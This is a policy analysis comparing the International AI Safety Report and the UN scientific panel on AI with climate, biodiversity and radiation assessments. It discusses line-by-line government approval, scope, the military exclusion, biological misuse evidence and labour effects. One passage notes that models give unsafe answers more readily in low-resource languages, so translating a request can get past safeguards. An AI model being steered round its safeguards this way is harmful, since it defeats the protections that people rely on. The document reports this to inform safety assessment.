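The 2026 edition also looks further ahead, with more specific scenarios for AI up to 2030. These draw on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. Such scenarios are more useful to policymakers than a statement that the future is uncertain. They also take the report a little beyond summarising settled findings, because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2030 against the evidence.

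### Which criticisms from 2024 still apply

Critics of the interim report complained that too few countries took part, that one government had set the procedures, that the report covered risks and not benefits, and that it relied on published sources. Later editions have addressed some of these complaints.

The report's panel began with 30 countries, out of 193 UN member states, and now has 29. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are still the only African countries on it, while the UN panel has eight African members. The reviewers have become more varied, and in 2026 they included the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia, but a government without a nominee has no more say than it had in 2024.

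The UK government (2025) states that the chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed on the procedural rules. But the UK published those rules on the same day as the first list of panel members, so the nominees may have had little time to do more than accept a British draft. They also did not publish rules of their own between the two full reports.

The International AI Safety Report acknowledges AI's benefits in healthcare, science and education but does not set out to assess them. The complaint that it assesses only risks therefore still stands, and the team has shown no wish to address it. Whether this omission is a fault depends on what a separate report is for.

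The team has partly answered the complaint about sources. In 2024 Bengio kept company representatives out to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee already worked for Sony. He then invited companies and civil society organisations to submit evidence for the next report. Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition and 18 reviewed the 2026 one. OpenAI joined the list in 2026, while Zhipu, a Chinese developer, dropped off it. These companies can correct errors about their own models, but the rules don't require them to reveal test results they would rather keep private.

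### Money, backing and a third edition

The UK government still supports the report. It commissioned the second edition, and the secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The Crown also owns the copyright, so British taxpayers very probably cover most of the running costs. Without a published budget, it is unclear how much Mila contributes, though its share of the work has grown, from two named secretariat staff in January 2025 to five in 2026.

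The chair's office says the report has the backing of "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate only if the two groups are combined. Bengio and colleagues count 29 nations, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN. "Backing" is also a generous word, since it means that a government nominated an adviser, not that it accepts the findings.

The United States has no nominee on the 2026 panel, though it had one for both the interim report and the first full report. The published list gives no reason for the change. American companies reviewed the draft and researchers at American universities helped to write it, so the report still had access to American expertise. But most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, and its absence from a panel that still includes a Chinese nominee weakens the report's claim to be a shared starting point for governments.

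It is also unclear whether there will be a third edition. Britain has promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a "suitable long-term international home", with no fixed end date. The same announcement kept Bengio as chair for 2025 only, but he also chaired the February 2026 edition. Each report so far was meant to inform a summit: Seoul for the interim version, Paris for the first full report and India for the second. If the report stays yearly, a third would appear in early 2027, a few months before the second Global Dialogue. It is not settled which summit that edition would inform or who would host the report, though several organisations could take it over from Britain.

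## How much say should governments have over the text?

Governments cannot overrule the scientists on any sentence of either AI assessment. Climate and biodiversity assessments instead use line-by-line approval, in which government delegates must agree to every sentence of a report's summary before publication. Supporters say that governments find it hard to dismiss findings they have already agreed to, while critics say that approval makes reports late and timid. Both claims have some merit, but approval explains less of governments' acceptance of the findings, and less of the delay, than people on either side usually assume.

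### Three older models

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It has 195 member governments and publishes a full assessment every five to seven years. The governments elect a bureau of scientists for each assessment cycle. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the bureau selects the authors from these nominees. Governments also settle each report's outline, schedule and budget before the authors start writing.

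Under the IPCC's rules (IPCC, 2013), governments can endorse a text in three ways. They "approve" the Summary for Policymakers, which means that delegates have discussed and agreed it line by line. They "accept" the much longer chapters, which means that they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated the wording. They "adopt", section by section, the longer part of the synthesis report that closes each cycle. Delegates therefore never negotiate most of what the IPCC publishes. They can still affect the chapters indirectly, because authors may alter an accepted chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary (IPCC, 2024).

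Experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, normally for eight weeks, and then governments and experts review the second for at least eight more. Authors must identify competing views that have significant scientific support. Unlike either AI assessment, the IPCC has a rule requiring it to publish the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies after a report is finished, so outsiders can check what a government asked for and whether it got it.

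The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012, copied much of this design. Its member governments decide what to assess, approve the scope and then approve the summary line by line. If they cannot agree, according to the platform's guide for authors, IPBES can form a smaller contact group to revise the summary and bring it back to the full meeting. The main difference from the IPCC is that IPBES authors also draw on indigenous and local knowledge, much of which has not been published in journals.

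The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is older than both. The General Assembly created it in 1955, when fallout from nuclear weapons tests was alarming the public. Governments supply data and can comment on the committee's work when it reports to the Assembly, but no meeting of all governments approves its text. In its 2020 resolution *Effects of atomic radiation*, the Assembly reaffirmed the committee's "independent role" and asked it to keep meeting every year. But the Assembly chooses which states belong to the committee, and each of those states picks the scientists who represent it.

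| Body | Who appoints the experts | Who approves the text | Cycle | Evidence admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments and observer organisations nominate; an elected bureau of scientists selects | 195 governments by consensus: the summary line by line, the chapters as a whole | Five to seven years | Mainly peer-reviewed research; other material if the authors justify it |
| IPBES | Governments and other organisations nominate; an elected expert panel selects | Member governments: the summary line by line, the chapters as a whole | About three years for most assessments | Published research, other reports, indigenous and local knowledge |
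| UNSCEAR | Each of 31 member states sends its own scientists | The committee's scientists; the General Assembly receives the report | Yearly report; large studies take several years | Published research and governments' data on radiation exposure |

### How delegates changed one sentence

The best-known approval dispute took place in Madrid in November 1995, over the summary of the IPCC's second report on climate science. The scientists' draft said that the balance of evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on the global climate. Delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, objected that the evidence was too uncertain. The scientists defended their reading, and the meeting considered many other adjectives. Eventually Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the IPCC, suggested "discernible", and governments approved the statement that "the balance of evidence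 suggests a discernible human influence on global climate".

Changing "appreciable" to "discernible" weakened the claim about size, because an influence can be big enough to detect without being big enough to matter. But the objectors left in the claim that scientists could now detect human influence, which was the news in the report and presumably what an oil exporter least wanted to see. The new word may even have been more accurate, since the chapter behind the sentence was about detection.

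After the meeting, the authors revised that chapter to take account of the comments and match the summary. In June 1996, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused them in the *Wall Street Journal* of a "major deception." The IPCC's rules allowed the revisions, but a procedure meant to protect the science from political attack had given critics material for one, and the lead author faced the accusation for years.

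Once governments had approved the text, none could easily dismiss the science in later talks as somebody else's opinion, though approval created no legal duty to cut emissions. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa, describes approved findings as a factual basis that all governments recognise. In July 1996, ministers quoted the Madrid sentence in a declaration that also called for legally binding targets. Oil-exporting states objected, and the conference only took note of the declaration. Saudi Arabia had agreed to the sentence but could still oppose what other governments wanted to do about it.

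### Does approval buy acceptance?

Some approved findings have gone almost unchanged into international agreements. In its 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, the IPCC found that keeping to that limit would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Governments wrote this figure into their joint decision at the Glasgow climate summit three years later. The 2022 Kunming-Montreal framework, in which governments set targets for protecting nature, likewise cites the IPBES finding that around a million species face extinction.

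However, the same 1.5°C report shows that governments can approve a summary without accepting its findings. Governments, each of which could object to any sentence, approved the summary in South Korea in October 2018 after "a hectic week of negotiations" (Bose and Raman, 2018, *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting*). The United States joined the consensus but declared at the same meeting that it did not endorse the findings. Two months later it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

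Courts have also relied on IPCC text that no delegate had negotiated. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges based this on an IPCC range of 25 to 40% for developed countries, which appeared in a chapter of the 2007 report but not in the approved summary. Governments had accepted the chapter as a whole, which was enough for the court to rely on it.

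UNSCEAR is the strongest evidence that a scientific body doesn't need governments to approve its text line by line. Its early reports gave governments common figures on fallout before the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. Its risk estimates still underlie the international radiation safety standards that many countries copy into national law. The scientific assessments for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, aren't approved line by line either, and governments have tightened the treaty several times based on them.

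It is hard to say how much approval adds, because nobody has produced an approved and an unapproved report on the same subject for comparison. The IPCC also has other sources of authority, such as its thousands of contributors and its formal link to the climate treaty. The experience of IPBES suggests that approval does not ensure that governments use a report. In a 2019 review coordinated by the International Science Council, an outside panel credited IPBES with solid assessments but wanted it to do much more to influence policy. I think approval helps most in later negotiations, where it saves diplomats from rearguing the science, and least with a government that has decided to reject the findings.

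### What approval costs in time

The approval meeting accounts for only a small part of the time needed to produce an IPCC report. Delegates spent about a week on the summary of the 2023 synthesis report and finished 49 hours late, according to IISD, a Canadian institute that reports on UN negotiations. The two main review rounds take roughly four months. Choosing authors, reading thousands of papers and redrafting take up most of the five-to-seven-year cycle. UNSCEAR is not quick either. It took about three years to publish its full study of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident.

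Government control over the schedule has done more damage. Since January 2024, IPCC members have argued over when to publish the three main volumes of the next assessment. In October 2026 they failed to agree for the sixth meeting in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). One group wants all three volumes published in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", when governments review their collective progress on climate change. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions after the stocktake.

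*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that were still under consideration. All four have the first volume appearing in April or May 2028. The dates for the last volume range from September 2028 to July 2029, so governments have spent almost three years on a difference of ten months.

The motives are disputed. The dpa report says that major oil, gas or coal producers are trying to delay the volumes because they reject demands for deeper emission cuts. Bomzan gives the other side's argument that the IPCC only selected the authors in August 2025 and that science should not have to fit a political calendar. China has argued that a compressed timetable would make it harder for developing countries to take part. The dpa explanation fits Saudi Arabia better than Kenya, which produces little fossil fuel.

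The same dispute delayed the IPCC's budget. Governments agreed the 2027 budget only on 4 December 2026, weeks before the funds ran out, and put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the climate science group, called the IPCC's announcement that work could continue "misleading" because the conditions would be so difficult.

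Long meetings also undermine the main argument for giving every government a say. When a 2025 session in China ran over by more than 30 hours, many delegates from small island states and the poorest countries had to leave before the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*.

### What approval costs in candour

Delegates sometimes remove inconvenient findings. In 2014, governments cut figures showing emissions by countries' income group from an IPCC summary, because some middle-income countries feared that others would use them in negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read.

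EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* argues that governments including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the message of the 2023 synthesis summary. IISD's milder account of the same meeting is that many delegations shaped the text and none dominated. Both accounts can be true, because several governments can each soften the sentences that matter to them without any one controlling the result.

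In the most systematic study of the process, *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared successive drafts and found that government review and approval usually made summaries longer, by 17 to 53% in recent assessment reports. Summaries shrank where a subject was politically sensitive and delegates could not agree. In the one summary that the researchers followed all the way through, the authors had made most of the changes before the approval meeting began. Added text can bury a warning as well as explain it, so a longer summary can still be diluted.

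Governments also influence the text before the approval meeting. A Cambridge University Press chapter on the *politics of approval* traces this influence from the election of the bureau and the agreement of the outline through the nomination of authors and the reviews. Delegates often receive the final draft a day, or even an hour, before the approval session. Removing that session would leave governments all their earlier opportunities to influence the text.

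Scientists may also understate risks even when governments do not intervene. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared past projections with later observations and concluded that scientists, including IPCC authors, had underestimated at least some important features of climate change. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism, which make alarming claims feel riskier to scientists than cautious ones.

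In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC did not think the research allowed a reliable estimate. That reasoning was defensible, but a reader who saw only the range could easily have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case. Writers of AI assessments face the same temptation to leave out severe risks for which there is little evidence, and keeping governments away from the text would not remove it.

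IPCC authors have also overstated risks. In a chapter of the 2007 impacts report, they claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a campaign group's report and had no sound scientific basis. Reviewers missed the error, and the IPCC expressed regret in 2010.

Over the long run, government approval has not stopped the conclusions from getting stronger. In 1995, governments approved the word "discernible" to describe the human influence on climate. In 2021, they approved the sentence that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The wording changed mostly because the evidence improved. For climate change, dilution seems to be a real but modest problem that mainly affects findings about who is responsible and what they should do.

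### Why radiation is an easier case than AI

AI scientists cannot assume that governments will defer to them as they do to UNSCEAR. Radiation has an agreed unit of dose, and a given dose does the same damage this year as it did last year. Researchers have followed survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs since 1950, which gives the committee decades of data on the same people. Governments, rather than companies, also hold much of the data on radiation exposure. AI has no comparable unit of capability or harm, and a study of one model may reveal little about its successor.

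Even so, politics affects radiation science too. According to the UN's summary of one of its debates in 2024, India welcomed a finding that nuclear power production exposes the public to low doses of radiation, and mentioned its plans to expand nuclear power. Iraq's representative attributed many cancers to radiation from recent wars. Governments seem happiest with an independent committee when its findings suit them, and they will probably dislike more of the findings on AI.

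### Who has left

The United States appears to be the only country that had announced its departure from the IPCC or IPBES by the end of 2026. President Trump ordered withdrawal from both on 7 January 2026, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). In practice, the country had left the IPCC earlier. E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* reports that the administration had kept its delegation away from the 2025 meeting in China, stopped funding the panel and nominated no authors.

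The IPCC replied that participation is voluntary and requires no formal announcement. It still had 195 member countries in March, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, IISD's reporting service. David Obura, who chairs IPBES, called the US decision "deeply disappointing" and had received no formal notice, according to Dialogue Earth's *Trump abandons international climate biodiversity and energy bodies*. Other countries have not followed. At the IPBES meeting in February, the EU welcomed three EU member states that had joined IPBES in 2025, and Latin American and Caribbean governments hoped that the United States would return (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

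American delegates helped approve the IPCC summaries of 2021 to 2023, but this did not stop a later administration from leaving the IPCC. Approval commits only the government that gives it, and only politically. The findings have lasted better because they are now part of treaty decisions and court judgments, which an American exit does not undo.

UNSCEAR does not appear in the memorandum. Radiation is less divisive in American politics than climate change, which explains the omission better than UNSCEAR's lighter rules do. In any case, the IPCC's worst trouble in 2026 came from governments that stayed. Members keep a veto that they would give up by leaving, and they can hold up a timetable for years.

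### Where the AI assessments stand

Of the five bodies, the IPCC and IPBES give governments the most control over the text. UNSCEAR comes next, because scientists picked by states must agree on its reports. The Safety Report gives governments less control, since their nominees can only advise and dissent, and the UN panel gives them the least. However, governments have more say in choosing the UN panel's authors than the Safety Report's.

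Line-by-line approval seems a poor choice for a yearly report on AI. A week of negotiation would be manageable, but a consensus rule would also let any government hold up the schedule or the budget, and a ten-month delay matters far more in AI than in climate science. Small delegations with few AI specialists would struggle to argue over technical sentences with the United States and China. A veto also might not win over the United States, the most important sceptic. It has walked away from the IPCC even though it could object to every line there, and it has also opposed the UN panel, which gives governments no such power.

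A drawback of the AI assessments is that governments don't have to say publicly whether they accept a finding. They could still do so, as they did in Glasgow, by endorsing particular findings in a political statement after the scientists have published. The Global Dialogue would be an obvious place to do it. Some governments would refuse, as four did with the 1.5°C report in 2018, but their refusal would be on the record and the scientists' text would not change.

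## Should an assessment cover all of AI or only the risks of advanced AI?

This question combines three choices that governments could make separately: whether to assess all AI or only the most capable general-purpose systems, whether to cover benefits as well as risks, and whether to include military uses. A report could, for example, cover the harms of every kind of AI but not the benefits, or cover both the benefits and harms of advanced AI in hospitals and armies.

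The UN panel's mandate covers a broad range of AI systems and effects, but only civilian uses. The Safety Report covers risks of advanced AI, and its statement of scope does not mention military uses. The report does not cover every risk of advanced AI. For example, the 2026 edition has no separate section on bias, such as a chatbot giving worse advice to one ethnic group.

The line between advanced AI and other AI is hard to draw. The original AlphaFold, for example, counts as a specialised system, but Bengio and colleagues classify AlphaFold 3, a later version, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt models of this kind to other tasks, such as predicting which proteins will interact. This matters for biological weapons, because some of the most worrying tools are specialised and a report that covered only chatbots and agents would miss them.

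### The case for a narrow scope

A narrow scope is attractive mainly because it allows technical depth. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* mentions a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lists about 1,600 AI risks, from discrimination to environmental harm. If the UN panel's 40 members divided these equally, each would have about 40 risks to assess, in addition to any work on AI's benefits.

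A broad body can also go deep if it splits into specialist groups, as the IPCC does and as Pouget and colleagues suggest for the UN, but each group then needs enough people, money and time. The IPCC can draw on thousands of contributors over several years, while the UN panel had four months. The argument that a narrower body can go deeper therefore depends partly on resources, and it would be weaker if governments gave the UN panel a much larger budget.

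Breadth has not yet made a report slow, although Pouget and colleagues also expected it to. The February 2026 Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025, and the UN panel's July 2026 report includes software security data from April, so the two were about equally current when published. However, the UN panel seems to have been quick only because it gave many subjects a few lines each, so breadth can lead to thin coverage instead of delay.

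Another argument for a narrow report is that governments would have less to disagree about. Pouget and colleagues warn that a wide scope creates more "surface area" for disagreements that could derail the whole process. For instance, a dispute over state surveillance could delay an uncontroversial chapter on software security.

A narrow report would still cover some of the most disputed science. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. An assessment can describe this disagreement among scientists by setting out both views. Setting out both views is less likely to settle a dispute between governments over surveillance, because the governments may object to the subject appearing at all. Avoiding such disputes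 would matter most if governments had to approve the text. They don't approve either AI assessment, so for now this is a fairly weak reason to narrow the scope.

A better reason to focus on advanced AI is that even a small chance of a catastrophe could justify a lot of scientific attention. Critics reply that this puts speculative dangers ahead of people whom ordinary systems are harming today. The best answer is that an assessment is most useful where governments know least, which is why Bengio and colleagues chose to focus on emerging risks. Privacy regulators already have years of cases to learn from. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities. This answer works well for Europe, but less well for a country that has no effective privacy regulator and would have to rely more on an international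 assessment.

### The case for a broad scope

Ordinary AI systems can do serious damage. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the Romanian Constitutional Court's annulment of a presidential election as the first over digital interference. Test accounts on a social media platform reportedly saw content supporting one candidate several times more often than content supporting a rival. The platform disputed this, and the role of its feed is one of several contested factors in the case.

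The recommendation algorithm behind a social media feed is not advanced AI. A report limited to advanced AI could cover the fake videos and voice recordings that generative models produce, but it would mostly leave out the algorithm that determines how many people see them.

A broad mandate could duplicate work that other organisations already do on these harms. UNESCO works on AI ethics, the UN has a human rights office, and many countries have data protection authorities. Pouget and colleagues themselves advise the UN to avoid duplicating existing international processes. But a body that works only on privacy is unlikely to compare evidence on privacy with evidence on elections or jobs. The panel also doesn't have to cover everything within a broad mandate. Pouget and colleagues suggest concentrating on the issues that most need international coordination, and the panel says it has picked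 some of the most pressing opportunities and risks.

The concerns of poorer countries are another reason for a broad assessment. The Global Observatory points out that governments differ in how much risk they face and how much they will accept. It argues that there is not much AI risk where few people use AI. To a government in that position, a report on the latest American and Chinese models can seem to be about other countries' problems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

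AI can harm a country even if few people there use it. A virus engineered with the help of AI, for example, could spread there from abroad. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judges that the global South is disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage. A report on advanced AI may therefore matter more to a health minister in a poor country than to one in a rich country, even if the poor country's government did not ask for it.

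A global review can miss what happens locally. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money services and a local language, and that safeguards may not fit these patterns of use. A review would probably overlook this if most of its studies came from Europe and North America.

The Global Observatory suggests two remedies. An outside observatory could monitor AI risks in as many countries as possible and pass the results to the UN panel. Alternatively, national bodies could assess their own risks and report them to the UN, as governments do with epidemic risks for the World Health Organization. The second option is cheaper for the UN and uses local knowledge, but some reports would be late and their quality would vary. It would probably work worst in the countries with the fewest AI specialists, which are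 also the least covered by published research. An observatory looks better for those countries, provided somebody pays for it.

### Do benefits belong in the same report?

Including benefits in an assessment gives more governments a reason to take part. It also makes scientific sense, because researchers often find benefits and harms in the same experiment.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a randomised trial of AI in mathematics lessons with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than students without AI. Students who used a tutoring version, which gave hints and led them through the reasoning step by step, did 127% better. But when researchers later tested what students had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The tutoring version reduced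 this harm.

A school authority needs to know about both the better practice scores and the later drop in performance, as well as the finding that the system's design accounted for much of the difference. An assessment limited to benefits or to risks would report only one of the two results.

The main worry about including benefits is that optimism will crowd out warnings. Many claims about benefits come from companies with products to sell, and scientists already face some pressure to sound more positive, as when Ireland's nominee complained about the tone of the interim Safety Report. UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, avoids the problem by not covering the economic benefits of nuclear technology, but Pouget and colleagues doubt that its approach would suit AI.

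A better protection is to hold claims about benefits to the same standard as claims about harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does this when it reports that AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Panel credits the result to AI combined with an existing network of clinics that made sure patients got follow-up treatment. A health ministry could use this finding, and it doesn't read as an advertisement because it implies that buying the software alone would achieve much less.

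A report that covers only risks is legitimate if its readers know what it leaves out. However, a government can't decide whether to use an AI system from such a report alone, because the decision also depends on what people would gain from the system.

### What the military exclusion removes

Resolution 79/325 restricts both the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue to "the non-military domain". The panel therefore leaves out military AI and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It also interprets the resolution as excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, but only where this concerns the military domain.

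The passage of the resolution that the panel quotes excludes AI "for military purposes" and does not mention chemical or biological weapons. The panel's reading is still reasonable. If a government's weapons laboratory asked a commercial chatbot for help with a nerve agent, it would be using civilian AI for a military purpose. The same use by a terrorist group or a lone attacker would remain within the panel's mandate. The panel does not explain how it would treat cases in between, such as a militia that a government arms and pays.

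Practical arguments support the exclusion. Governments would probably not have adopted the resolution without a vote if it had allowed UN-appointed scientists to examine their armed forces. Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons separately, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. Scientists without security clearance might learn little, because armed forces keep much of their work secret. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar obstacle in assessing biological and chemical risks, where data on how states use AI is often classified.

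Secrecy only partly justifies leaving military AI out of an assessment, because ordinary research can address some of the important questions. For example, researchers can measure how often an image-recognition system mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons would benefit from an agreed account of the evidence. They won't get one from the UN panel, and they won't get much from the Safety Report, since its 2026 contents list has no section on military AI.

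The exclusion also seems to have affected what the panel writes about civilian risks. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes documented AI-assisted cyberattacks to "criminals and bad actors". Bengio and colleagues say that both criminal groups and state-associated attackers are using general-purpose AI in their operations. A government trying to protect its hospitals or power stations needs to know about both, because a state can usually spend more and persist for longer. Caution about the military boundary is a likely reason for the panel's wording, though it may have had others.

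The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also gives it little room to explain fully why countries develop AI so quickly. The panel warns of a race to the bottom caused by competition between corporations and between countries, but it can say little about military rivalry, which is plausibly one of the reasons that countries compete.

### One risk in both reports: biological misuse

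A terrorist group or an individual using AI to make a dangerous pathogen is a good test of the two approaches, because an assessment could cover it under either mandate.

The Safety Report spends seven pages on biological and chemical risks, starting with what AI systems can do. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. AI systems can also supply some of the practical know-how that scientists normally learn by working in a laboratory.

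They then ask whether these abilities would help a real attacker. Researchers investigate this with "uplift studies", which compare people who have access to an AI system with people who have only the internet. Asking the participants to make a weapon could break national laws or international treaties, so researchers often give them similar but harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

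Early uplift studies found little or no effect, though their samples were small and possibly unrepresentative. Bengio and colleagues cite a more recent study from Anthropic, an AI developer, which found that AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic had little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product, but outside researchers should still try to repeat the study. Bengio and colleagues say larger studies are needed.

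They also cover specialised biological tools. Researchers have used an AI model to design a significantly modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria, not people. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Another study found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and most of these were fully open source, so anyone could download them.

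The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers biological risk mainly in one bullet point, in a list of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The panel writes that studies show AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic are poorly understood. The executive summary also lists biotechnology among the fields open to misuse, and a box on cybersecurity has one sentence about AI helping private actors to spread biological threats.

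| | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Seven pages, shared with chemical risks | One bullet point and two passing mentions |
| Evidence cited | More than 70 works, including uplift studies, comparisons with experts and surveys of biological tools | No reference for the main statement; one for a passing mention |
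| Stated confidence | AI can give relevant help, but its effect on the overall risk is very uncertain | AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood |
| Stated gaps | Few realistic studies; some results withheld; less work on chemical risks; tests of single tools, not whole workflows; unclear whether novices or experts gain more | The extent of the risk and the conditions for a deliberate pandemic |
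| Safeguards discussed | Refusing harmful requests, restricting access to tools, screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new diseases | None specific to biological misuse |

The Safety Report is between three and four times as long as the UN panel's report, so it had more room. But the seven pages would still fill about two if they were shortened in proportion.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and Bengio and colleagues broadly agree that the danger is growing and that nobody knows how large it is, but Bengio and colleagues give readers more that they can check or use. The Panel says "studies show" without naming one, so a minister's adviser could not tell whether the studies tested biologists or beginners, or whether they measured real laboratory work or answers to written questions. Bengio and colleagues explain that an attacker still needs equipment, regulated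 materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures. They add that companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, so governments might be able to intervene there even if a chatbot's safeguards fail.

The UN panel's wording is also slightly more confident, although the panel offers much less evidence. Its claim that AI is lowering the expertise threshold may well be correct, but the bullet point does not mention that Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed. The panel cites their Safety Report elsewhere, so it could have fixed this by citing it here too.

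The military exclusion does not explain the gap, because the panel treats misuse by non-state actors as part of its mandate. Lack of time is a more likely reason. The panel may also have left the subject to the Safety Report, though it does not say so.

A broad report can still cover some subjects in depth. The same UN report has a detailed box on cybersecurity, which describes how AI models found a 27-year-old flaw in a widely respected operating system. It also reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month the year before. The panel could have treated biology in the same way. But it has to choose which subjects to cover in depth, whether in a broad report or in thematic briefs. Its list of possible future briefs includes the environment, child safety, space and financial markets, but not biological misuse, although the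 panel says it may add other subjects.

### Labour markets and languages

The comparison is closer on jobs, which both reports cover. The Safety Report gives the subject five pages, and the UN panel's economics chapter is less than two pages long. The Safety Report is better on the effects researchers have measured so far. For instance, it reports that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

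The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains better than Bengio and colleagues whom the research leaves out. It notes that most studies cover wealthy countries, large firms and formal jobs, so policies based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI use by occupation is scarce outside the United States, but they say less about informal work. The panel also warns about "AI washing", in which companies make false or exaggerated claims about AI, and says this is a particular problem when they blame AI for layoffs.

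The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats the subject more briefly, which has led it into at least one weak argument. It contrasts a 15% relative fall in employment among young American workers in exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect, and takes this as evidence that the same technology has different results under different national institutions. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the difference could be due as much to age as to country. According to Bengio and colleagues, national studies found no clear effect on overall employment in either country, and the American decline appeared among younger workers.

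The panel also made a smaller slip. Its executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but its economics chapter says roughly 60%, compared with 1940, and only for the United States. Specialist reviewers with more time would probably have caught both problems.

The broad scope of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI helps most with language. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data. The panel gives medical examples from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations needed for useful AI but remain unserved. Recent studies suggest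 that the performance gap between dominant and underrepresented languages isn't narrowing.

Differences in how models perform across languages affect safety as well as fair access. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A developer that tested its safeguards only in English would miss this weakness, and an attacker anywhere could exploit it by translating a request. Even a report limited to the risks of advanced AI would therefore need to cover this weakness, though it could leave questions of fair access to others.

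## Can an assessment keep up with AI and see what companies know?

The UN panel showed in September 2026 that appointed scientists can publish an assessment within weeks of an event. Getting the evidence is harder, because a few companies hold much of it and largely decide what to release.

### The evidence dilemma

Suppose a government is considering whether to require safety tests before hospitals can use AI agents. If it acts now, it may choose tests that don't predict how the agents behave on a ward, and hospitals will spend money on them without making patients safer. If it waits for several years of accident data, the agents may harm patients in the meantime. Both AI assessments describe this evidence dilemma. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the two dangers more equal weight in its governance chapter than in its executive summary. It writes in the chapter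 that governments must either decide "with insufficient scientific grounding now" or wait until it may be too late to intervene.

Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes. First, the science is immature. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave. Second, developers know things about their systems that nobody else does. More research funding would help with the first problem, but it would not make a company publish its internal tests.

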